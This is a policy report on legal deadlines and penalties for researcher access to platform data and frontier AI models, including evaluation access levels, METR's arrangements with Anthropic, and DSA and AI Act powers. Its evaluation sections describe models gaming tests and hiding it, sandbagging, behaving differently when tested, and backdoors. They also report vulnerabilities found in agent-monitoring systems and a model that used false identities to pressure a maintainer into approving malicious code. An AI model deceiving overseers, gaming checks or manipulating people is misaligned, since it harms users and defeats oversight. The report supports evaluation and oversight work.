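The company also needs to know when it has finished. The law could give the researcher 15 working days to report a defect and the authority 10 more to decide whether the complaint is valid. If it is, the delivery would count as late from the original deadline. If the researcher reported nothing in time, the delivery would stand unless the company had hidden the defect. Without a cutoff, a company could face penalty claims years later over a missing column that nobody had needed.

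The researcher may not know that something is missing, because she has never seen the full dataset. For public data, she can compare what she received with a sample of what users saw, as in the tests of Instagram and TikTok. For internal data, the authority or an auditor would need to examine the company's systems. Section 154A would allow this, since regulations made under it may include powers of inspection and audit.

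Project DISCO raises the opposite concern, that researchers may misunderstand internal data the company collected for another purpose. It proposes a formal mechanism for companies to check that researchers use the data responsibly and don't draw misleading conclusions. If that mechanism let a company delay or block publication, the research would no longer be independent. Good documentation and a named contact who answers questions within a few days would prevent many of the same mistakes without giving the company control over the findings.

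### Who can start a penalty, and when delay still pays

A regulator with sole power to seek penalties can treat similar cases alike and skip trivial ones, but it can also pursue almost no cases, as the FDA has done with late clinical trial results. An authority that can both order access and impose penalties already knows the facts, but it may hesitate to start a legal fight with a company whose cooperation it needs for other applications.

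Researchers have the strongest reason to act on a missed deadline. The law could let them ask the authority to rule on whether a delivery is late, and require it to answer within ten working days. The authority would have to spend time on some weak complaints, but without this rule a researcher could report a missed deadline and hear nothing for years.

A fine may still be too small or too unlikely to change what a company does. A company that cares only about money gains from delay when

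*C* > *p* × *F*

where *C* is the cost of disclosing the data, *p* is the chance of a penalty and *F* is its size. *C* includes the work of preparing the data and any loss of customers after a damaging study.

For a company with an annual turnover of €10 billion, the DSA's maximum fine of 6% would be €600 million. Its average daily turnover is about €27.4 million, so the maximum periodic penalty of 5% would be about €1.37 million a day, or €41 million over 30 days. The table shows these amounts multiplied by different probabilities that the company will have to pay.

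| Chance of a penalty | Expected cost of the maximum fine | Expected cost of 30 days of periodic penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | €300 million | €20.5 million |
| 10% | €60 million | €4.1 million |
| 1% | €6 million | €0.4 million |

If disclosure would cost the company €20 million, the maximum fine makes delay unprofitable once the chance of paying it exceeds about 3.3%. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. If the company expects a fine of €40 million, the amount X was fined for its failures on researcher access, the chance would have to exceed 50% for delay to be unprofitable.

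A late decision weakens both penalties. At an interest rate of 8%, a fine of €600 million that arrives after 27 months costs the company the equivalent of about €505 million today. The effect on a periodic penalty can be much larger. If the regulator takes 300 days to reach a decision, the daily penalty starts then, and the company delivers 30 days later, it pays €41 million for 330 days of delay, or about €125,000 a day. If the company expects a 10% chance of such a decision, its expected cost falls to about €12,500 a day, less than 1% of the maximum daily penalty. It could also deliver on day 299 and pay no periodic penalty.

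If the penalty counted from the original delivery date, a company would no longer benefit from a slow investigation. The authority would still have to prove the breach and hear the company before collecting the money. A company that objected in good faith might owe a large sum because the authority took a long time to reject its objection, so the law could exclude any days the authority takes beyond its own time limit.

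The formula leaves out other reasons for complying, which probably led most clinical trial sponsors to report without being fined. It also treats disclosure as avoidable, although delay normally only postpones it. Delay is worth most to a company when the research will soon lose its value, such as just before an election.

Fines don't suit the authority itself, because they would move public money around and might leave less for staff. Section 154A allows regulations to require fees from both applicants and companies. The authority could refund an applicant's fee if it missed a deadline, and companies' fees could pay for more staff. The refund would be a modest incentive, and high application fees would exclude poorer researchers.

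### How a queue defeats a deadline

By May 2026, EU authorities had received 49 applications for non-public platform data. If one authority had all 49 and could decide four a month, it would need just over 12 months to finish, whatever deadline the law set. Within the DSA's 80 working days, or about 3.7 months, it could decide about 15 and would be late with the other 34. To decide them all on time, it would need to decide about 13 a month.

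New applications make this worse. The 49 arrived in nearly seven months, or about seven a month. At that rate, the queue would grow by three a month and reach 85 after a year. Someone who applied then would wait about 21 months if the authority dealt with applications in order.

The authority could still meet every deadline by refusing more often. If a refusal over missing documents took an eighth of the work of a full assessment, the authority could decide all 49 of the original applications within 80 working days by fully assessing ten and refusing 39. At most ten researchers would then get data.

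Reducing the work for each application helps as much as hiring people. If 25 of the 49 researchers could use a standard dataset that the authority had already checked, and each of their applications took a tenth of the usual work, the queue would take less than seven months. Orben and colleagues propose a secure repository that would hold the most urgently needed platform data before anyone applied. Approved researchers would not have to wait for the company to extract data, but the repository might lack what they needed or hold an old version. According to Gardener, the taskforce's final report therefore keeps an important role for direct connections to platforms, especially for research that needs real-time data.

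Scraping and donated data would let other projects avoid the queue. For example, researchers at Born in Bradford, a long-running health study, want young people to be able to donate data on what they see online. Today the researchers mostly have to ask children how many hours they spend there. Donated data wouldn't include the results of a platform's internal experiments, so some projects would still depend on the intermediary. If the intermediary handled every request itself, Britain could end up with a single queue like the one that caused complaints in Finland. Boutopoulou expects the intermediary to take time to set up, because its funding, governance and technical design are still undecided.

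### Measuring whether the law works

In its impact assessment for the UK's new power, DSIT hoped that access would improve understanding of online safety and make the country a leader in research. These are sensible aims, but nobody could use them to judge after two years whether the deadlines were working. Four figures would be a better way to judge that.

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
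|---|---|---|
| Median days from application to usable data | All applications, including unfinished ones | Successful cases alone look too fast |
| Share refused | Refusals by reason, with withdrawals listed separately | Applicants may withdraw because they expect a refusal |
| Share delivered complete | Deliveries that pass the test in the law on the first attempt | Researchers may not notice missing data |
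| Research published | Projects with public results two and four years after delivery | Good studies can take longer, and weak ones also count |

The median wait is the most useful single measure, but it can mislead if it covers only the researchers who received data. Suppose 100 researchers apply in the same month. A year later, 40 have received usable data, after a median of 90 days, and 60 have been refused or are still waiting. An authority could advertise a typical wait of 90 days even though most applicants have no data. It should instead report how many of the 100 had usable data after three, six and 12 months.

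An authority should not aim for the lowest or highest possible refusal rate, because approving everybody may mean it is careless with people's records, and refusing most applicants may mean its rules are unclear. The reasons for refusal help to distinguish these cases. Many refusals over missing paperwork would mean the form should be improved, and many over security would suggest that universities need help with secure computing.

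Publications matter because the public pays for the scheme in order to learn something, but the first ones will come too late to guide early decisions about staff or time limits. Authorities should not favour projects that seem likely to produce striking results, because a careful study that finds no harm is also useful.

The government does not yet collect the most basic of these figures, the median time from request to access, for the National Data Library, a related portal for public-sector data. An MP, Ben Spencer, asked for the median in October 2026, but the reply, in UK Parliament's *Research* (2026), did not include one. Most of the portal's datasets need no approval, so a median for all of them would be close to zero. A few require a licence from the organisation that publishes the data. Applicants have to wait for these licences, but the government does not track those requests.

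## What outside evaluators of frontier models need and what they get

Laws on platform, health and financial data mostly require companies to hand over records. External evaluators of frontier models also need some records, but they mainly need to run the model, often thousands of times, under conditions they choose. Developers usually decide who may do this, for how long, and what the evaluators may publish.

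The closest equivalent to platform data would be logs of real conversations. *The Accountability Paradox* (Burnat and Davidson, 2025) argues that AI safety research depends on knowing how systems behave in ordinary use, which such logs would show. But logs only cover situations users have already created. If nobody has yet put the model in charge of a company's payments, the logs can't show whether it would steal. An evaluator has to build a realistic simulation of that situation and see what the model does.

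### How an alignment evaluation works

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a coding model cheats and then hides it. She could proceed as follows:

1. She defines the behaviour. The model cheats if it edits the tests that grade its code, and hides this if its final report claims that the code works.
2. She writes tasks in which cheating is possible and tempting, plus similar tasks without the loophole for comparison.
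3. She runs each task many times, because a model can respond differently to the same prompt.
4. She reads the results, usually with the help of another model, and checks a sample by hand.
5. She changes the conditions, for example by telling the model that nobody will review its work, and measures whether it cheats more.
6. She looks for innocent explanations, such as unclear instructions.

A model that never cheats in a test may be honest, or it may not have found the loophole. The evaluator can check whether the model is able to find the loophole by explicitly asking it to. If it succeeds, its good behaviour in the main test is stronger evidence of honesty.

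Evaluators need many runs to detect rare behaviour. If a model cheats once in 1,000 runs on average, the evaluator has a 26% chance of seeing it cheat in 300 runs and a 95% chance in 3,000. If a developer limits her to a few hundred runs, she could therefore find no cheating in a model that would cheat every day once millions of people used it.

Recent models also often suspect that they are being tested, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The paper reports that the evaluation group Apollo Research raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception.

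### What each kind of access adds

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four levels of access:

- Black-box access lets an evaluator send queries and read the outputs.
- Grey-box access adds limited information from inside the model, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word.
- White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights (the numbers that training has set) and its activations (the values it computes while processing a prompt).
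- Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model.

The table applies these levels to the coding example.

| What the evaluator gets | What she can do with it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Count how often the model cheats |
| A version without safety training or filters | Find out what it can do when nothing makes it refuse |
| The model's written reasoning | Check whether it noticed the loophole and planned to hide its use |
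| Probabilities of the next word | Measure how close it comes to a false report, even if it rarely writes one |
| Fine-tuning, which means training the model further | See whether a few examples bring out a habit that prompts did not |
| Activations and weights | Compare what happens inside the model during true and false reports |
| Training records | Check whether the developer accidentally rewarded cheating |
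| Interviews with staff and internal test results | Learn whether engineers have seen it cheat in their daily work |

METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's written reasoning found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Answering takes a developer little time, but the evaluator has to trust the answers.

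A model's reasoning is also imperfect evidence. Casper and colleagues cite research in which language models' explanations of their decisions did not match how the models had reached them. An evaluator who finds a plan to cheat in the reasoning has learned something important, but she can't conclude much from not finding one.

An evaluator who can see a model's next-word probabilities may need far fewer test runs. If the model gives a particular false answer a 0.1% probability, she can read that figure directly instead of running the model about 1,000 times, on average, to see the answer once. This works best for short answers. In a task that takes the model several hours, the decision to cheat may depend on hundreds of earlier steps, so she still has to run the whole task repeatedly.

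Access rules should list the permitted methods instead of just naming an access level. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box and treat it as white-box only when evaluators can also change the mathematical objective of the training. If a law promised "grey-box access", a developer and an evaluator could reasonably disagree about whether it included fine-tuning.

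### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues argue that query-only access is too weak for a rigorous audit. Evaluators can't try every possible prompt, so they test the ones they think of and can easily miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger. A finite number of queries can prove that a model has a failure but can't rule out others.

White-box access allows a more systematic search. An evaluator can calculate how each small change to a prompt would affect the output, and use this to adjust the prompt step by step towards one that makes the model fail. She can also alter the model's activations directly, which may expose a problem that no prompt she tried had triggered.

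Query-only access also makes it hard to examine the parts of a product separately. When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the model may have declined or a separate filter may have blocked the answer. The difference matters if someone later steals the model or uses it without the filter. A developer that knows the test questions can also train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

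The strongest experimental evidence for deeper access comes from fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely removed a model's safety measures. Testing the original model with ordinary prompts would not have revealed how fragile those measures were.

They also point out that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by working on an open model, whose weights anyone could download, and then trying the same prompts on the closed ones. This partly supports both sides, because the researchers needed full access to a model to find the attacks, but not to GPT-4 or Claude 2. An evaluator can't rely on this method, though, because a closed model may have faults that no open model shares.

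Examining a model's internal activity is a promising but unproven way to evaluate it. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If an evaluator found no trace of a user's politics in the model's activations, this would be better evidence that the model doesn't adapt its answers to those politics than any number of sample conversations. But a capable model's activations probably do reflect that a user has called herself a conservative, even if the model gives everyone the same answer. The evaluator would then have to show how the model uses that information, which is much harder. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect and that thorough analysis of large models remains an open problem.

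*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an audit requires at least query access. Queries provide concrete evidence of how the specific system would behave in practice, and they work regardless of its internal design. They also avoid some of the risks of stronger access. A developer's description of its training method has none of these advantages, because a model may not behave as its developer intended.

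When Google lobbied the EU on the draft AI Act in 2021, it said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. Source code does reveal little about what a model has learned from its training data, but that is no argument against giving evaluators access to activations or letting them fine-tune the model.

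The two academic papers are compatible, since one sets a minimum level of access and the other explains why that minimum is often inadequate. How much access an evaluator needs depends partly on what she finds. If ordinary queries show that a model sabotages its users' work, she doesn't need its weights to prove it. Deeper access becomes much more important when the queries reveal no problems and a company wants to release the model because it appears safe.

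Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access based on how much is at stake. Queries and basic information might be enough for a minor update. A significant jump in capability would call for grey-box access and substantial information, including details of the developer's own tests. They would reserve white-box access for the largest advances, for release decisions that depend on the evaluation, and for cases where technical tools can protect the developer's secrets. The scheme requires someone to judge how large an advance is before the evaluation starts, and the developer has the best information and a reason to call it minor.

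### Deeper access without copying the model

An evaluator can work with a model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues describe an interface through which she submits an analysis and receives only the results. The developer could also give her full access to a mock model, so that she can write and correct her tests before the developer runs them on the real one. An evaluator who needs more freedom can work in a secure room at the company. These arrangements resemble secure processing environments for health data, except that the evaluator also has to change and retrain the model.

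Even if the weights stay on the server, some results can reveal them indirectly. For example, an evaluator who received a model's weights multiplied by certain activations might be able to reconstruct part of the model. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure in which a developer can object to a particular request and someone else rules on the objection. The DSA's amendment request has a similar purpose, but the authority that issued the order rules on it.

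Charnock and colleagues also propose safeguards that other industries already use, including accounts that expire automatically and logs of everything an evaluator does. They recommend naming an employee to coordinate the work, which could prevent many delays. More advanced tools let outsiders run calculations on data they can't see, but these tools need to become easier to operate and more efficient for very large models. A legislator who wants evaluators to have deep access soon would probably have to rely on secure rooms and supervised interfaces.

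### What evaluators get by agreement

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to model internals, training data and internal test results "highly limited". Outside evaluators need the developer's consent even to query a model before its release.

Evaluators often have little time as well. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Anthropic released it in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 also had one week. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days (four weeks) is appropriate for most model evaluations.

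Charnock and colleagues say that in one to three weeks, evaluators can usually find only obvious problems, using existing tests. They seldom have time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed for technical reasons. Deep access is also less useful if it lasts only a few days, because evaluators need time to learn how to use it.

Longer tests require more supervision by the developer's staff and may delay the release. The developer may also keep changing the model during those 20 working days, so that the evaluators' findings describe a different version from the one the public receives.

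Other arrangements in 2026 lasted longer and gave evaluators more internal access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. This let METR study systems that the public could not yet use but that the companies' staff might already have been relying on.

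Two other projects examined the systems that developers use to monitor their own AI agents. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks at OpenAI and found several vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Evaluators who find a fault therefore need access again to check the repair. A METR staff member also spent three weeks at Anthropic and found new vulnerabilities in part of its monitoring and security systems.

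On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced a more open-ended arrangement with METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave six METR employees equipment and workspace in its offices. According to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (Akinai, 2026), they have almost the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and the company can't veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

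| Evaluator and company | Access | Duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release | 7 days or less | Results appeared in Anthropic's own report on the model |
| METR, four developers | Best internal models, with raw reasoning | 29 days, 16 February to 16 March 2026 | METR published a report and stated where redactions mattered |
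| METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI | System for monitoring AI agents | About 21 days | METR published its findings |
| METR staff member, Anthropic | Part of the monitoring and security systems | About 21 days | METR published its findings |
| METR, Anthropic's research speed | Internal data and about 15 interviews | 79 days, 12 August to 29 October 2026 | METR published a report, but Anthropic could redact non-public information |
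| Six METR employees, Anthropic | Internal tools and systems | Announced 15 October 2026 | METR publishes its results, with some redactions if Anthropic requires them |

METR appears in five of the six rows, partly because it publishes so much about its work. The pattern also suggests that very few organisations get deep access. A university team that wants to test something different has no obvious way to get the same terms.

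Evaluators may also need help to run dangerous tests safely. Anthropic says that during a test by the UK institute, its model Claude Mythos 5 invented false identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. According to Bot Mutiny, the institute's investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. An evaluator with only a week may be tempted to start before properly isolating the model from the internet.

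### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access to internal records in the summer and autumn of 2026. METR was assessing how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The assessment is a good example of what outsiders can learn from records and interviews, and of what a company can stop them from publishing, though it isn't an alignment evaluation.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over 11 weeks. They received data on training methods, computing power and headcount, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models.

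METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a factor close to 1.3 or 3. Its main measurement was a factor of 1.9. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could still claim that progress had jumped once, with the model Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Scores from newer internal models made that claim much harder to defend.

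Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

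METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers know that the published figures are only part of the evidence, but they can't check the rest. An access law should at least protect this right to describe redactions. Without it, a company could remove the most important evidence and leave a report that looked complete.

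METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic cancelled this part of the investigation before METR had reached a conclusion. Because the agreement was voluntary, METR could report the cancellation but could not insist on finishing the work. A legal order that named the data in advance would have given METR an enforceable right to it.

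METR has criticised Anthropic despite the arrangement. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Among other faults, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

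These reviews show that an evaluator can depend on a company's goodwill and still disagree with it in public, though they can't establish whether METR would have been harsher with a legal right to return. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Testing without an agreement

Anyone can test a released model as an ordinary customer. But the product's safety filters may hide what the model can do, and usage limits may rule out the number of runs needed for reliable statistics, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Testing this way also can't start until after the release, when any harmful behaviour may already be affecting users.

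Terms of use are another obstacle, because they generally forbid customers from bypassing safeguards or seeking harmful answers, and a safety test may have to do both. A developer can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal who sends the same prompts, so its automated checks may suspend both accounts. The researcher could then lose access halfway through a study and be unable to repeat her experiments.

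In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers offer a "safe harbor" to people who test their models in good faith. Developers would promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed accepted rules for reporting flaws. They would also protect these researchers from account suspensions, for example by letting an independent body vet them in advance or by offering a fair appeal process. The second promise matters as much as the first, because researchers can't test a model after losing their accounts. The UK taskforce's proposed protection for researchers who scrape platforms addresses a similar fear of being sued.

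A safe harbor could also attract people who only pretend to do research. Requiring testers to register and to report dangerous findings privately before publishing them would reduce this risk. But registration would let the developer see which accounts belong to testers and give them a more cautious version of the model. An independent body could prevent this by keeping the list of testers and releasing a name only when the developer wants to suspend someone.

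Some developers run their own programmes for outside researchers. Casper and colleagues mention OpenAI's Preparedness Challenge and its Red-Teaming Network, whose members look for harmful behaviour. These programmes can give researchers support that ordinary customers don't get, but the company chooses the participants. Longpre and colleagues considered such programmes too underfunded, and their participants too similar, to replace independent access.

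Researchers can also avoid asking for permission by studying open models. They can download the weights and apply every white-box method without telling the developer. This is a good way to develop new tests, but the results may not hold for a closed model that another company trained differently. Neither open models nor a safe harbor would give researchers the training records or unfiltered version of the closed model they want to test.

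### Who chooses the evaluator

Developers have practical reasons for wanting to choose their evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything that bears on safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. It therefore shows the information to a few evaluators and lets them report their conclusions. By the time of the update, Anthropic had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

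Anthropic looks for evaluators who understand how tests of frontier models can go wrong, for example because a model behaves well during training only to avoid being changed. The company also expects evaluators to own no shares in it and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Besides METR, it works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it was in early discussions with Hugging Face, which hosts open models. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. A legal right of access for any applicant would be of little use if the applicant's test was poor or nobody else could repeat it.

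The developer also has to trust the evaluator's security. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information, since the key worked only for public models. It still treated both incidents as near misses and increased its security spending.

Evaluators have begun to set standards for themselves. A 2025 standard called AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for external evaluations, including enough technical access to assess the characteristic being evaluated. Charnock and colleagues note that AEF-1 doesn't specify when each method is necessary. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the 2026 assessment, but it used free computing credits from the company. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and had a colleague without that conflict review this person's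 work.

These rules cover money and personal interests, but not an evaluator's dependence on access. METR can refuse a company's money, but it still needs the company's permission to study its internal models. Any evaluator in this position has a reason to avoid questions that might stop the company from inviting it back. A legal right to access would reduce this pressure and help evaluators whom no company would choose, including those with a record of finding embarrassing faults. Casper and colleagues expect developers to have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires them to grant it.

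Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to put so much weight on verifying and auditing companies' safety claims. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could check. She thinks better standards will have to come from open evidence that many people can examine, and can't develop if the public has to rely on a few experts' private judgment. On this view, giving more evaluators access would help only if they could also publish enough of what they saw.

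Mowshowitz accepts that without some of Anthropic's redactions, there might have been no METR report at all. He supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company, which could let lawmakers see the evidence METR had to leave out.

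## Which AI laws let outsiders in, and by when

No law in the EU or the United States yet gives independent researchers a right to test a frontier model by a set deadline and penalizes developers who miss it. Some laws contain parts of this right. The DSA lets researchers request data, but only from large online services. The EU's AI Act lets a public authority demand access to the model itself. US measures mostly give access to the government or require companies to publish information.

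### ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the DSA. OpenAI had declared 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold. Until then the category contained only Google Search and Microsoft's Bing, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

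The additional duties, including researcher access, begin four months after the Commission notifies the company. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* gives the deadline as January 2027, while PPC Land gives it as the end of December 2026. The difference hardly matters, because four months from 31 August is 31 December.

OpenAI's EU base is in Dublin, so the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is the responsible Coordinator, and applications for ChatGPT data will join its queue. A researcher who applies on 4 January 2027 should get a decision by about 26 April, leaving aside public holidays and extensions. If OpenAI then uses every opportunity to object, the procedure could last until late August, not counting the time needed to deliver the data.

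The DSA already covers some AI products because they are part of other designated services. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X's recommender systems and Grok, the AI chatbot built into X. Google Search includes AI Overviews, which summarise search results. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted-researcher access to study whether these summaries draw readers away from news sites. That conflicts with Katrin Weller's statement, less than two weeks later, that no application had succeeded. AlgorithmWatch may have applied but not received any data.

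A chatbot with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU falls outside Article 40 of the DSA, however capable its model is. A model that its developer sells only to other businesses probably does too. The threshold is based on audience size, which is a poor guide to the risks of a model that writes code inside a few thousand companies.

### Search or the whole chatbot

The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it answers some questions by searching the web and others from the model alone. The 159.1 million users are users of the search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that most people use ChatGPT for ordinary chat, which does not necessarily involve a search.

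The designation doesn't appear to separate the two functions, but it may not cover both. Vermeulen and Lemoine compare it with that of Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its private messages. If the designation covers only search, a researcher could ask how ChatGPT chooses its sources for a question about an election, but not how it responds when a lonely teenager talks to it for hours without triggering a search.

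The broader reading relies on Article 34, which requires a designated company to assess the risks from its service and "related systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify as a related system. If so, researchers would have a good argument for access to chat data as well, because Article 40(4) covers research into the risks that Article 34 describes. The Commission also expects to be able to investigate "any related system", which partly supports this argument. But it has not ruled on the chat function, and OpenAI could challenge the broader reading in court.

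The first applicants can avoid this dispute by asking about search, for example which news sites ChatGPT cites and how a model change affected the selection. A team that needs chat data should explain in its application how the chat function affects a risk that the DSA names, such as harm to minors or mental well-being.

### What researchers could get from OpenAI

Article 40(4) covers non-public data. The delegated regulation's examples come from social media, but several have close equivalents at OpenAI:

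- Samples of search queries, with the answers and the sources ChatGPT cited
- Results of tests that OpenAI ran before launching a feature
- Records of changes to the rules on what ChatGPT refuses to discuss
- Measurements of how often answers on voting or health were wrong

Internal test results could be the most useful records for alignment research. If OpenAI had measured how often ChatGPT agrees with users who hold a false belief about their health, a researcher could argue that she needs the results to study a risk to public health. She would be less likely to get results on whether a coding model cheats, because the DSA's list of systemic risks does not clearly include sabotaged software.

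Conversation logs raise a serious privacy problem because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers, and those details stay in the logs even after users' names are removed. A Coordinator would probably require a secure processing environment and a small sample, and might approve access only to statistics.

Researchers are very unlikely to obtain model weights. They would have to prove that their project needs the weights and that the request is proportionate. OpenAI could then object that disclosure would endanger its trade secrets and security, and would have a strong case. It could also dispute whether weights count as "data".

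A larger limitation is that Article 40 gives access to data, not to a model that evaluators can run. A Coordinator can order OpenAI to hand over last month's test results, but the article does not clearly let it order OpenAI to provide enough computing power for 3,000 new tests and a version of the model without safety training.

The other route, Article 40(12), covers data that are publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. This works well for a social network, where everyone can see the same post, but ChatGPT writes a separate answer for each user. A researcher could argue that answers available to anyone who asks are public, so OpenAI can't forbid her from collecting them automatically, just as the Commission decided that X can't forbid automated collection of public posts. OpenAI could reply that an answer doesn't exist until someone requests it. Nobody has settled this yet, and a researcher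 who starts collecting answers now risks losing her account.

If OpenAI refuses to comply, it faces the DSA's usual penalties of up to 6% of annual turnover, plus daily payments after a Commission decision. The DSA sets no deadline for finishing such a case, so penalties could take a long time. The Commission designated the shopping platform Temu in May 2024, opened proceedings five months later and fined it €200 million in May 2026, almost two years after designation, for failing to assess risks properly. At the same pace, OpenAI would be fined in the summer of 2028.

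### The AI Act's access powers

The AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to document them. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as a loss of human control. The Commission has had the power to enforce these duties, through its AI Office, since 2 August 2026.

*Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) lets the Commission demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. A scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to make such a request.

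The European Commission's *Article 92* page describes the stronger power to evaluate the model. The AI Office may use it when the provider has given insufficient information, or to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the scientific panel. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents EU countries. The Commission can then request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It must give the purpose of the request, a period for providing access and the possible fine.

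In July 2026, the European Commission followed with detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Access can include model weights, the computers that host the model, and tools to inspect and change the model's state while it runs. It can extend to everything the provider's own employees may use. This is far more than any researcher could get under the DSA, and it would allow nearly every method in an alignment evaluation.

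Several of the rules address problems that external evaluators have had with voluntary access. The Commission can specify a minimum speed and number of queries, so a provider can't comply by offering an account that allows only a few hundred runs. Technical restrictions must not materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, which keeps the test questions secret.

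The Commission sets the deadline in each decision, and the provider must give access "without undue delay" within that limit. A provider that wants more time must apply before the deadline and give reasons, and the Commission must consider whether an extension would harm the investigation. The regulation sets no standard period and no maximum extension, so neither the provider nor anyone waiting for the results can know in advance how long the provider will have.

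### Outsiders who work for the Commission

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It chooses them through an open call, from a standing list, by public procurement or directly from the scientific panel. This could give an external evaluator deep access to a frontier model without the developer's consent.

However, the Commission decides which model she examines, why and when, and she can't apply for access to pursue her own research. She must also protect the confidential information she sees, and the regulation gives her no right to publish her findings. If she found that a model hides its mistakes, the public might learn of it only if the Commission chose to disclose it.

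The independence rules could exclude some experienced evaluators. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider shared ownership, staff or resources, and any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. METR's close working relationship with Anthropic could therefore count against it, though such links do not automatically disqualify an evaluator under the regulation. The Commission may have to choose between an evaluator that knows frontier models well because developers gave it access and one that has no ties to developers but much less experience.

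Providers can object to an expert's independence or qualifications but have no veto. The Commission may end the appointment if the provider's evidence "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. This high standard should stop providers from delaying an evaluation with weak objections to one expert after another.

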